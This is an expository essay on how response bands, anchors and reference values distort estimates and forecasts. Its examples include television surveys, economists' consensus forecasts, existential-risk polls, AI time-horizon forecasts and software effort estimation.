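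A much larger study, *Design of Web Questionnaires* (Toepoel, Vis and colleagues, 2006), found the same effect among 2,393 members of a Dutch online panel, some of whom typed in their own answer instead of choosing a band. The share reporting more than 2½ hours of television was 22.0% on the low scale, 53.6% on the high scale and 52.1% with no scale. Only the low scale seems to have distorted these answers, probably because the high one was closer to how much television people actually watched. For birthday parties, the answers without a scale fell between the other two, with 25.6% reporting that they attended more than 17 a year on the low scale, 39.4% with no scale and 44.6% on the high scale.

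Schwarz and Hippler think that people take the middle of a scale as the average and its ends as the extremes. Most people cannot count their hours of television because the evenings blend together in memory, so they estimate, and someone who considers herself a typical viewer may choose a band near the middle. The scale's effect on answers disappeared when people could refresh their memory with a programme guide, and it was stronger when they reported on someone else's behaviour. Toepoel and colleagues likewise found the largest effect for television and the smallest for days spent on holiday, which are easier to remember.

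These findings are about recall, but there are good reasons to expect a similar effect on estimates of task time. Someone estimating how long a stranger would need for an unfamiliar job has no past occasions to count, much like a person reporting on someone else's television habits. If she thinks the job is medium-sized, she may choose a middle band whether the list runs from 15 minutes to 4 hours or from 4 hours to two weeks. An estimator who has timed many similar jobs should depend less on the list. We can't tell from the television percentages how large either effect would be.

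Bands can also change what people think a question means. When researchers asked people how often they felt "really annoyed", those given a low-frequency scale later described more extreme annoyances as typical, apparently because they had inferred that the question was about rare and serious ones. Similarly, a programmer who sees a list of long bands might assume that moving the customer records includes removing duplicates. Her estimate would then be higher because she was estimating a bigger job, not because she had misjudged the original one.

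The bands also affect the people who read the answers. Schwarz and Hippler describe a study in which experienced physicians were more likely to consider a twice-weekly symptom serious when the patient had reported it on a low-frequency scale. A manager might similarly see "4 to 8 hours" as a big job if it is the highest band on the form, and as a small one if it is the lowest.

### Spreading probability over the bands

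Some forms ask for a probability for each band instead of a single choice. People who know little about a question tend to divide probability evenly among the possibilities they have in mind, so their answers depend on how the question divides up the possibilities. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

The classic demonstrations describe the same event in different words. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, and so a probability near 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities, and so a probability near 1/7.

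Fox and Rottenstreich tested this in 2003, including on questions where people had some relevant information. In one study, participants read an excerpt from a letter recommending a job candidate and estimated the probability that the candidate would succeed. For 32 of them, the wording of the question suggested two outcomes, success or failure, and the median estimate was 0.40. For the other 41, it suggested a comparison with all the applicants, and the median was 0.23. In the second group, 28% gave exactly the probability implied by an even split among the applicants, compared with 6% of the first group.

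Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether comparing an event with a whole group always makes it sound less likely. They asked about a collection of outcomes for which an even split gave more than 1/2. The mean estimate was higher with the group wording (0.72 compared with 0.61), although only 42 people took part.

Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five studies with 603 Americans, after registering their plans. They again found the effect for the job candidate and for the collection of outcomes, but it was weaker than in 2003. They found no consistent effect for one of the other probability questions or for a choice between a fixed option and a riskier one. The bias therefore looks real but modest. This evidence is unusually relevant because people do forecast things like next week's weather and job applications.

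*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* reports an experiment that varied intervals rather than the wording of a question, which makes it closer to time bands. People at a liberal arts college divided financial aid among household income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the arbitrary choice of brackets greatly changed the amount for households with incomes of $75,000 or less. Dividing a budget is different from judging a probability, but the result makes it plausible that someone sorting a hundred tasks into time bands would spread them too evenly.

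A simple model shows how large the effect could be on a form. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. With n bands, this gives

$$P_i = (1-\lambda)\,s_i + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $s_i$ is the probability that a person's evidence supports for band i, and λ is the weight on an even spread. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports a 30% chance that a job will take more than 8 hours, and λ is 0.3. One form has the bands under 1 hour, 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and over 8. Only one of the five bands is above 8 hours, so she gives this outcome 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 1/5 = 27%. Another form has the bands under 8 hours, 8 to 16, 16 to 32, 32 to 64 and over 64. Four of the five are now above 8 hours, and her answers for them add up to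 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 4/5 = 45%.

Knowledge should reduce λ. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model of how people judge probabilities, people combine examples that come to mind with a starting assumption that all the alternatives are equally likely. If this assumption counts as one imaginary job in each band, someone who thinks of N real jobs gives the even spread a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{n}{N+n}$$

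With five bands, λ is 1/3 for a person who thinks of 10 jobs and 1/10 for one who thinks of 45. A few well-chosen past examples could therefore help a forecaster more than a more careful choice of bands.

No choice of bands is neutral in any case. *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations* describes a market in which UK chemists bet on the scores that chemistry departments would receive in a national assessment. Scores could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The market divided them into eight intervals: 2 or below, six steps of a quarter of a point, and above 3.5. A trader who spread probability evenly over the intervals would give a score of 2 or below a 12.5% chance, while one who spread it evenly over the scores themselves would give it 50%. The organisers presumably had good reasons to expect few scores below 2, but their choice of intervals also passed that expectation on to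 the traders. (The market wasn't a test of this effect, so nobody knows whether it changed the prices.)

### What an anchor does to a whole distribution

Asking for several probabilities can also show whether an anchor changes people's certainty. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, asked 732 people in the United States about the price of a double room in four-star hotels in central Rome for one Saturday night in February 2023. Some estimated the average price. Others drew a histogram of the prices across 16 intervals of $50, from $0 to $799.

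Before answering, some participants said whether the average was higher or lower than $134, the lowest real price that night, and others compared it with $546, the highest. They didn't know where these numbers came from. A control group drew the histogram without an anchor. The researchers paid participants up to $5 for accuracy and registered their main hypotheses in advance.

| | Low anchor | No anchor | High anchor |
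|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, estimated directly | $292 | – | $481 |
| Average price, from the histogram | $339 | $363 | $418 |
| Standard deviation of the histogram | $141 | $151 | $134 |
| Skewness of the histogram | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The anchors moved the direct estimates apart by $189 and the histogram averages by $80. The anchoring index, calculated from medians, was 0.53 for direct estimates and 0.16 for histograms.

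Part of this reduction could come from the histogram's own intervals. Spreading the prices evenly over them would give an average of about $400 whatever the anchor was. But an even spread also has a standard deviation of $231, so a histogram that gives it a weight of λ must have a standard deviation of at least 231√λ. If everyone used the same weight, the high-anchor group's average standard deviation of $134 limits λ to about a third. That could shrink the gap from $189 to $126, but not to $80. Holm and colleagues had expected a reduction for other reasons, including that a single price has less in common with a histogram than with a single-number answer.

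Without an anchor, the histograms were positively skewed, meaning they had a longer tail toward high prices. The high anchor removed most of this skew, but the low anchor did not change it significantly.

Both anchors also made the histograms narrower, by 7% and 11%. This result is less certain, because the researchers hadn't planned to compare standard deviations alone. Their registered measure was the standard deviation divided by the mean, which fell only with the high anchor. Participants who saw the high anchor were further than the control group from the true average of $279.50, yet they expressed less uncertainty. The prices were from the past, but participants couldn't easily look them up, so the task was closer to a forecast than to a memory test.

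Narrower histograms suggest that anchors make people overconfident. An earlier series of experiments gives only weak support for that idea. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, ran six experiments with 612 people in total, who gave a low and a high value for quantities such as the area of Singapore. In four experiments, people tried to give ranges that would contain the true value half the time. In the other two, the target was 90%. Some participants saw another person's best guess before giving their range, and others wrote down their own. These are the results for unfamiliar quantities in two of the experiments:

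| Before giving the range | 50% ranges containing the true value | 90% ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| No best guess | 35% | 35% |
| Saw another person's best guess | 33% | 31% |
| Wrote down own best guess | 47% | 45% |

The 90% ranges did no better than the 50% ones, so people were severely overconfident with or without an anchor. Seeing someone else's guess moved the centre of the range toward it but didn't significantly increase overconfidence. Ranges were narrower after seeing a guess in one experiment, but a later experiment didn't confirm this. People who had seen a guess rated their ability to estimate the quantity at 5.1 out of 10, compared with 4.3 for people who had seen nothing.

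People were less overconfident when they wrote down their own guess, but keeping a guess in mind without writing it down had no effect. The first result counts against Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that ranges are too narrow because people adjust too little from a best guess. If that were the cause, writing the guess down would make no difference or increase overconfidence.

These findings all concern general knowledge, and most participants were students. For familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, people's 50% ranges contained the true value about half the time. Forecasters who regularly see how their estimates turn out may perform more like this. The more cautious conclusion from both studies is that an anchor reliably moves the centre of a distribution and may narrow it slightly.

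### Turning a band into a number

To average answers given in bands, an analyst must first replace each band with a number. For a band of 1 to 8 hours, the arithmetic midpoint is (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 hours. The geometric midpoint, which is halfway between the ends on a logarithmic scale, is √(1 × 8) = 2.83 hours. The analyst's choice of midpoint therefore changes the value assigned to the same answer by a factor of 1.6.

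The disagreement grows with the width of the band. If the top of the band is r times the bottom, the arithmetic midpoint exceeds the geometric one by a factor of

$$\frac{1+r}{2\sqrt{r}}$$

This is 1.06 when r is 2, 1.25 when r is 4, and more than 2 when r is 16, so the convention hardly matters for bands like 2 to 4 hours.

For wide bands, the better choice depends on how tasks are distributed within the band. If they are spread evenly in hours, 4.5 is both the median and the mean. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, there are as many tasks between 1 and 2 hours as between 4 and 8. The median is then 2.83 hours and the mean about 3.4. A manager adding up hours for a budget would want the mean, while a researcher who averages logarithms would want 2.83.

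When people supply a range themselves, its geometric midpoint is a reasonable substitute for a best guess that nobody wrote down. In Block and Harper's experiments with 50% ranges, the best guess for unfamiliar quantities was on average 2.1 times the low value, and the high value was 2.0 times the best guess. There is less reason to trust the midpoint of a band printed on a form. A programmer who expects 75 minutes and one who expects 7 hours would both choose 1 to 8 hours, and both answers would become 2.83 hours.

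Bands can also distort a measurement of anchoring. The programmers' median estimates of 6 and 9 hours gave a logarithmic index of 0.18. Suppose they had made the same judgements but answered in bands, and the manager then used geometric midpoints:

| Bands containing the two medians | Midpoints | Logarithmic index |
|---|---|---|
| Both in 5 to 10 hours | 7.1 and 7.1 hours | 0 |
| 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 hours | 5.7 and 11.3 hours | 0.30 |
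| 1 to 8 and 8 to 64 hours | 2.8 and 22.6 hours | 0.90 |

The manager could conclude either that the reference figures had no effect or that they almost completely determined the answers. An experiment on anchoring should therefore ask for a number, even if the form it is meant to improve uses bands.

### Open bands at the ends

The highest band usually has no upper limit, so it has no midpoint. On the low television scale, people who watched 3 hours a day and people who watched 8 would both choose the top band. That band covers the same viewing times as five bands on the high scale. The high scale loses information in its lowest band, which contains 62.5% of the answers.

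Suppose the highest band for task times is "over 8 hours" and three jobs take 10, 40 and 160 hours. An analyst might treat the band as 8 to 16 hours, continuing the pattern of the lower bands, and give all three jobs its geometric midpoint, 11.3 hours. This is close for the first job but too low by a factor of 3.5 for the second and 14 for the third. The geometric mean would fall from 40 hours to 11.3. The median of a larger set of jobs would not change as long as fewer than half of them were in the top band.

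An open band can also hide an anchor's effect. If one reference figure led to a median estimate of 12 hours and another to a median of 30, both medians would fall in the open band, and the anchors would appear to have had no effect.

This loss is arithmetic, so it affects forecasts as much as recall. Its size depends mainly on how many answers fall into the end bands. When Holm and colleagues removed the top and bottom intervals from the hotel histograms, the estimated gap between the anchor groups, adjusted for age, gender and education, fell only from $79 to $77. A form on which a third of the answers are "over 8 hours" would be much less reliable.

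Adding more bands at the top would record answers in more detail, but it can also change them. In the television study, people reported more viewing when the scale had more bands for heavy viewers. Letting people write in a number when they choose the highest band would capture the detail without adding bands.

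## Forecasts made with a reference value in view

Forecasters usually know the latest value of the quantity they are forecasting, which can be both an anchor and useful evidence. To show that a forecast is too close to that value, researchers need to know how close it should have been. They can calculate this when people forecast from a graph in a laboratory, and they can estimate it when economists have made the same kind of forecast every month for years. Doing so is much harder for a single forecast about AI or human extinction.

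### Forecasts from a graph

Suppose a quantity varies around a steady average and has no trend. The best forecast then depends on its autocorrelation, which measures how strongly high values tend to follow other high values. Write α for the autocorrelation between neighbouring values, X for the latest value and μ for the average. The best forecast of the next value is

$$F = \alpha X + (1-\alpha)\mu$$

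This has the same form as the weighted average used for anchors, with the latest value as the anchor and α as the correct pull. *Order effects in judgmental forecasting* (Theocharis and Harvey, 2015) gives the example of a series with an autocorrelation of 0.5 whose latest value is 8 points above the average. The best forecasts for the next three periods are 4, 2 and 1 points above the average. If α is 0, the forecaster should ignore the latest value and forecast the average for every period.

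People tend to treat unrelated data points as if each one depended on the one before. Theocharis and Harvey cite several experiments in which people did this, including one by Reimers and Harvey in 2011.

The number of Atlantic hurricanes in one year is almost no guide to the number in the next (α is about 0.04), so the best available forecast is the average of the series. In one experiment, 60 students each saw 13 graphs of these numbers, each covering 30 years, and forecast the following five years. Half of the students saw the data points joined by a line, and the others saw separate dots. Forecasts for the first year were on average closer to the latest value with lines (2.5 hurricanes away) than with dots (3.0), and further from the average of the series (2.4 with lines and 1.9 with dots). Joining the dots therefore made people less accurate.

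The effect is easiest to see in the graph that ended in 2005, a year with 15 hurricanes, which was far above average:

| First-year forecasts after 2005 | Lines | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the latest value | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Average distance from the average of the series | 5.0 | 3.4 |

If nearly all the forecasts lay between the average and 15, these distances imply a pull of about 0.53 with lines and 0.36 with dots. The correct pull was close to 0. Both estimates are rough because they come from one graph and 30 students per group. The students were also acting as advisers to an insurance company, which may have made them expect too many hurricanes regardless of the latest value.

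Anchoring may not have caused all of this. In a second experiment, 80 students spread an imaginary £100 over the possible numbers of hurricanes in the next year, once for each of two graphs that shared 29 of their 30 years. One graph ended with 9 hurricanes in 2004 and the other with 15 in 2005. Students who saw lines bet much more on 10 to 14 hurricanes after the second graph than after the first. Students who saw dots bet about the same amount both times, although the 15 was just as visible to them.

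Anchoring on the latest value should have affected both the people who saw lines and those who saw dots. A line probably encourages people to see a pattern in the data and continue it. When the students in the first experiment described their strategy, 18 of the 30 who saw lines mentioned following the pattern at the end of the graph, compared with 8 of the 30 who saw dots. So part of what looks like anchoring may be people continuing a pattern that isn't there. Those people need to learn that the points are unrelated, and thinking harder about how far to move from the latest one may not help them.

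According to Theocharis and Harvey, people who forecast several periods ahead use the latest data point as the reference value for their first forecast, then use each forecast as the reference value for the next, adding a little random error every time. If these errors are independent and each has a typical size of s, the accumulated error in the fifth forecast has a typical size of √5 × s, or about 2.2s.

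A forecaster can avoid this build-up by making the most distant forecast first. Theocharis and Harvey tested this with 120 students, who each saw four series of 35 points and forecast the next five. One series had a trend, one had a seasonal cycle, and the other two had neither but differed in autocorrelation. Students who began with the fifth period made more accurate forecasts than those who worked forward from the first, especially for the more distant periods. Of those who began with the fifth period, some then filled in the rest from left to right and others from right to left. The direction mattered only when the best forecasts followed a strongly curved path.

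This change requires no extra resources, so it is attractive to anyone who forecasts monthly sales, but it doesn't remove the latest value as an anchor. Someone who starts with the fifth month probably still adjusts from the latest figure, but in one larger step.

### Economists and last month's figures

Professional forecasters know far more about their subject than students know about hurricanes, and they learn every month how wrong their forecasts were. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, Campbell and Sharpe (2007) tested whether this knowledge and feedback protect them from anchoring. They used survey data from the early 1990s to March 2006, in which economists forecast US statistics such as retail sales, new home sales and consumer confidence shortly before their release. The consensus forecast is the mean of the economists' answers.

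The economists had all seen last month's figure, so the method relies on their errors instead of an unanchored group. It uses the same weighted average as before, with E as the consensus forecast, A as last month's figure and U as an unbiased forecast:

$$E = (1-w)U + wA$$

The forecast has moved from last month's figure by E − A, which equals (1 − w)(U − A), and it still has w(U − A) to go. Since the unbiased forecast is right on average, the remaining distance is also the average error. Dividing one by the other gives

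$$\text{average of (result} - E) = \gamma\,(E - A), \qquad \gamma = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

If γ is 0, the direction in which the economists moved from last month's figure doesn't help predict their error. If γ is positive, they tend to move in the right direction but not far enough, and the pull is w = γ/(1 + γ).

For consumer confidence, Campbell and Sharpe estimated γ at 0.71, which implies a pull of about 0.4. When economists forecast a rise of 6 points, confidence rose on average about 4 points more than they expected. For retail sales, γ was 0.25 and the pull was 0.2. With last month's figure as the anchor, the estimates of γ were positive for all ten series and significant at the 1% level for six. For a few series, the average of the last three months fitted better than last month's figure.

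The main exception was consumer prices without food and energy. Economists forecast a monthly rise of exactly 0.2% in 117 of 176 months, so there was hardly any variation in the forecasts to analyse.

This method has an advantage over many anchoring experiments because nobody has to decide beforehand how informative last month's figure was. U already includes the weight that figure deserves, so the regression measures only the excess weight economists give it.

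Campbell and Sharpe also tested whether economists anchor on last month's figure or are just cautious in general, which would make their forecasts too close to any ordinary value. They estimated separate coefficients for the forecast and for last month's figure. If economists anchor, the two coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. For consumer confidence they were 0.76 and −0.74, and most of the other series had a similar pattern. Leaving out months that followed unusually large changes made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on a few strange months.

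A more serious problem is that the data are averages. Suppose last month's confidence figure was 100 and this month's will be 110. Each economist has private evidence that points to 110, plus or minus an error of their own. Knowing that this evidence is unreliable, each sensibly moves only 60% of the way from 100 to the figure it suggests. Averaging the forecasts cancels the errors but not the caution, so the consensus is 106. The regression would show a pull of 0.4 even though no economist had made a mistake.

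This explanation works best for series such as consumer confidence, where high months tend to follow high months and last month's figure is a sensible starting point. It works badly for retail sales growth, where a weak month tends to follow an unusually strong one. A cautious economist would then start from a different figure, but the consensus still leaned toward last month's. The retail estimate is therefore better evidence of anchoring than the consumer confidence estimate, although the lean is only half as large. Forecasts from individual economists would settle the question of anchoring more directly, because shared caution of this kind would not make each person's own errors predictable.

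Campbell and Sharpe also acknowledge that economists may have strategic reasons for the forecasts they publish. For instance, an economist who wants to protect their reputation might prefer not to stand out. The consensus doesn't show whether an economist believed the number or only thought it was safe to publish.

Bond traders seem to have adjusted the consensus for this bias, which would otherwise have led them into avoidable errors. Campbell and Sharpe split each surprise into the part that γ predicted and the rest, then compared both parts with the change in US government bond yields from five minutes before a release to ten minutes after it. Yields responded strongly to the unpredictable part for almost every series, but had no significant response to the predictable part.

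Companies often give their forecasters a reference value on purpose. A computer produces a statistical forecast, and a planner then adjusts it. Fildes and Goodwin's 2007 survey suggests that companies combine judgement with a computer's forecast in about half of cases. To check whether a planner stays too close to the computer's forecast, a company can run the same regression on its own records, with that forecast in place of last month's figure.

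Suppose a planner raises forecasts by an average of 100 units and sales then exceed the adjusted forecasts by an average of 20. If the same ratio holds for smaller and larger adjustments, γ is 0.2 and the pull is 0.17. A negative γ would mean the planner adjusts too much. Using one planner's record also avoids the problem of averages.

### Percentages, odds and human extinction

Regressions of this kind need many forecasts with known results, so they can't help with events that have never happened. Researchers can still vary how they ask about such an event and see how much the answers change.

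The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament held from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity. The participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

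The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, it gave examples of low-probability events and asked for the estimate in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. But the institute changed the response format and added the examples at the same time, so the surveys can't separate their effects:

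| | Without rare examples | With rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | – |
| "1 in X" odds | – | 1 in 15 million |

Examples of rare events may act as anchors, or help people understand what a very small probability means. The odds format may also matter, because people usually see percentages in questions such as who will win an election, and long odds with lotteries. It is also easier to write "1 in 10,000,000" than 0.00001%, and people who think in whole percentages can't choose anything between 0 and 1%.

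Simple anchoring would have trouble explaining a difference this large. Suppose, generously, that percentages pulled people toward 50% and the examples pulled them toward 1 in 300,000, roughly the lifetime chance of dying from lightning. Even if people had copied these anchors exactly, their answers would have differed by a factor of 150,000, which is smaller than the gap between the surveys. Some respondents may instead have used the examples for comparison, judging extinction less likely than a familiar rare event and choosing longer odds.

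Saying that the anchor pulled people's answers by any amount also assumes that they already had answers of their own. Many respondents had probably never considered the probability of extinction. They might have been sure it was unlikely but had no view on whether that meant 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. If so, their numbers came mostly from the form, and neither median is a good measure of what the public believes.

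A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement suggested a way to test whether the examples or their format mattered more. One group would see rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would see common examples written as odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin toss and 1 in 100 for death in a car accident. The first group should give lower probabilities than the second if the examples matter more, and higher ones if the format does. To measure each effect separately, researchers would need to randomly assign people among all four combinations of examples and format.

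Repeating the test with experts would be useful because people often cite their estimates as a reason to take the risk from AI seriously. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, speaking personally, was surprised by the size of the effect on the public but expected a smaller one in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another reader agreed but pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If using odds lowered the experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, it would fall from 6% to about 1 in 17,000.

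The tournament's participants also seem to have been hard to sway. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. If another person's probability were a strong anchor, the two sides should have moved closer together. However, participants had made their own forecasts before these discussions, and people may defend a number they have written down. The discussions also can't show how a different form would have affected the first number.

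### A forecast of AI time horizons

Forecasters of AI progress usually have both a recent measurement and a trend in view. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast in January 2026 and explained it in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She started from the longest 50% time horizon that METR had measured at the time, about 5 hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied a figure somewhat below 20 hours for the end of 2026. Because progress might have sped up recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours and an 80th of around 40.

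At first sight this looks like a typical case of anchoring followed by too little adjustment. She took a number from a trend, saw a reason to go higher and raised it by about a fifth. In March she thought the forecast had been far too low.

However, a forecaster without any bias could have arrived at the same number. After METR's next update, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new data, put recent growth at about ten times a year. At that rate, 5 hours would become 50 in a year. The old trend gives roughly 20. The January median of 24 hours is what the weighted average on logarithms gives with a weight of 0.8 on 20 and 0.2 on 50:

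$$20^{0.8} \times 50^{0.2} \approx 24$$

One interpretation is that Cotra would have said 50 hours on her own and the old trend had a pull of 0.8. Another is that she thought the old trend was four times as likely as the faster one to describe the coming year, and averaged the two accordingly. Her own account is closer to the second. It was also reasonable to doubt that the faster growth would last. *METR Time Horizons* itself predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a large share of computing spending and can no longer grow so quickly.

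Her other forecasts that day also look like ordinary extrapolation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 169. In a poll, optimism about AI exceeded pessimism by 4.4 percentage points, and she forecast a gap of 4 points because she saw little reason for it to change. Both a person who anchored on the latest figures and a careful forecaster with no better information would have given much the same answers as she did.

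An earlier forecast shows how a supplied figure can cause an error without any anchoring. In December 2024, Cotra answered a survey that asked for leading AI companies' revenue a year later and gave a baseline of about $4.5 billion. She later concluded that she had multiplied this baseline by the growth she expected, which gave $17 billion. The survey's organisers eventually put the result at $30.5 billion. The baseline may have been too low, since a friend who looked into it thought the true figure was about $6.4 billion. With that baseline, the same growth would have given $24 billion.

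An error in the baseline changes a forecast made this way by the same factor. The baseline's pull on the forecast is 1 on a log scale, far higher than in most anchoring experiments, because the forecaster is using the baseline as data. A correct baseline would have helped her, but a warning about anchoring would not.

Cotra revised her January forecast for time horizons after seven weeks, and her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she didn't take the estimate literally, giving more weight to the individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents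 had also completed some precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

Some of this revision comes simply from the higher starting point. Her January median implied growth of about 4.8 times a year. Ten more months of growth at that rate would take 12 hours to about 44. To reach 100 hours, she also had to expect much faster growth than before. (The two forecasts aren't quite comparable, because the January one was for the longest horizon anyone would report, while the March one was for the true value, which she doubted METR would be able to measure.)

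She more than quadrupled her earlier number, which is evidence against a strong pull from it, but the trend could still have pulled on her January forecast. Her January range also looks narrow in hindsight. If it described a bell curve on a log scale, it gave about a 1% chance to a time horizon above 100 hours, which was her best guess by March. Holm and colleagues found that anchors made people's histograms of hotel prices slightly narrower, and the trend might have had a similar effect here. But trusting one trend too much would also make a range too narrow. The March guess was a forecast too, so it can't prove the January one wrong.

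Another of her forecasts hardly changed. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI systems would do all AI research and development without people by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she writes that 10% feels about right again, and that for the first time she sees no solid trend that would rule it out for the near future. She may have returned to 10% because she had already published that number, or she may equally have lowered her estimate a little after the criticism and raised it again after the new evidence. We can't tell which from one person's account, even one as open as this.

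There is no comparison group of similar forecasters who had the same evidence but a different reference value. A better experiment would give everyone the full table of past time horizons and both growth rates, then ask a randomly chosen half whether the year-end figure will be above or below 20 hours, and the other half whether it will be above or below 50. The form would explain that the number was chosen at random. Showing some forecasters the old trend and others the new one wouldn't be enough, because the groups would have different information and should give different answers.

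With a pull of 0.2, the medians would differ by a factor of (50/20)^0.2, or about 1.2. If individual forecasts typically vary by a factor of two, the experiment would need about 225 forecasters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A panel of a few dozen experts would probably be too small to detect it. The difference would also be smaller than the effect of choosing between the two trends, which changes the year-end figure by a factor of 2.5.

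## Estimates of how long a task takes, by people and by language models

An AI system's time horizon depends on which tasks it completes and how long those tasks take people. When nobody has timed a person doing a task, the time has to be estimated, and some measures of AI progress now use a language model to estimate it. Irrelevant numbers can greatly shift people's estimates of how much work a task takes. There is less evidence about models, and much of it concerns how long a model takes to do a task itself rather than how long a person takes.

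### Irrelevant numbers in software projects

Aranda and Easterbrook (2005) ran a real version of the manager's invented experiment, with reference figures of 2 and 20 months instead of hours. Participants read documents about a software project and estimated how long it would take. Some copies contained an implausible guess of 2 months from someone with little experience, and others a guess of 20 months. The mean estimates were 5.1 months for the first group and 15.4 months for the second, according to Çalıklı and Alhamed (2025) in *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*.

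The anchoring index is 0.57 in months and 0.48 on a log scale. If the weighted average is the right model, the guess counted for almost as much as everything else the participants knew about the project. These figures come from means, so a few very long estimates could have inflated them. It's hard to justify giving nearly half the weight to a novice's implausible guess, though a comment in a project file might be a real clue that reasonably gets some weight.

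Çalıklı and Alhamed list other information that has influenced software professionals' estimates, including obsolete requirements, the client's budget, and the effort that went into an old system the client wants to replace. The effort that went into the old system is some evidence of the new one's size, and the client's budget may reflect advice from somebody who knows the work. An estimator therefore has more reason to consider these than obsolete requirements.

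Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik (2010) varied the question they asked estimators instead of the documents the estimators read. Software professionals read a description of a website for reserving dinners for employees who work late, with eight user stories (short descriptions of something a user wants to do). One group estimated how many hours the work would take. The other group first said how much of it the developers could finish in one week, or 30 working hours, and then estimated the effort for the rest. The median estimate was 220 hours in the first group and 85 hours in the second. (Even if the 85 hours left out the first week, the total would be only 115.) A second version, in which the professionals imagined doing all the work themselves, gave medians of 200 and 120 hours, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

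Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik thought that people had anchored on the 30 hours. People may instead be too optimistic about what fits into a week. A programmer who thinks three of the eight stories would fit could get 80 hours for the whole job by simple proportion, without anchoring.

To test their explanation, they varied the period that students considered before estimating how long a friend would need to copy out 24 pages of a book by hand. Some students first said how many pages the friend would finish in half an hour, and others how many in two hours. The median estimate was 270 minutes (about 11 minutes a page) in the half-hour group and 420 minutes (17.5 minutes a page) in the two-hour group. Optimism would explain this difference only if people were more optimistic about half an hour than about two hours, so the result favours anchoring.

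These medians also show why the choice of scale matters for durations. In minutes, the index is (420 − 270) / (120 − 30) = 1.67. An index above 1 means that the medians were further apart than the anchors. A weighted average in minutes cannot produce this if the weight is at most 1. On a logarithmic scale, the index is ln(420/270) / ln(120/30) = 0.32, because the anchors differed by a factor of 4 and the medians by a factor of 1.6. The index in minutes is high because both anchors were far below the answers, and a moderate proportional change in a long estimate amounts to many minutes.

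### Time limits and the apparent size of a job

Deadlines are probably the most common numbers that people see before estimating how long work will take. Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, propose that a longer time limit makes the work itself seem larger, which they call scope perception. People learn from experience that big jobs usually get long deadlines, so they may infer a big job from a long deadline, even when they know that the deadline has nothing to do with the work.

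In their first experiment, 116 workers solved the same digital jigsaw puzzle for a flat $3. The researchers randomly gave each worker a 5-minute limit, a 15-minute limit or no limit, and everyone finished in time. About 600 other people acted as judges. They saw pictures of the puzzle, learned that the limits were random, and could earn up to $1 for accurately estimating the average time. Some judges made their first estimate for workers with the 5-minute limit, and others for workers with the 15-minute limit.

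| Time limit | Workers' mean time | Judges' mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.24 minutes | 3.49 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 2.75 minutes | 6.89 minutes |
| None | 2.23 minutes | – |

With the longer limit, the judges' mean estimate was twice as high, while the workers' mean time was only about 1.2 times as high, an increase that may be due to chance. Treating the limits as anchors gives the judges a logarithmic index of 0.62. The judges had good reason to expect some increase, since people might relax when they have more time, but they greatly overestimated it.

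To compare this with ordinary anchoring, Goswami and Urminsky asked other judges about a worker with no time limit. These judges said whether the worker would take more or less than 5 minutes or, in another group, 15 minutes, then estimated the time. Estimates exceeded the given number for 35% of the 5-minute group and 7% of the 15-minute group.

A judge who knows that workers had at most 5 minutes can't sensibly estimate more than 5. If a third of judges would otherwise have done so, the limit would lower the average estimate without changing how large the puzzle seemed. Goswami and Urminsky call this truncation and set out to distinguish it from scope perception. Truncation probably accounts for some of the gap between 3.49 and 6.89 minutes.

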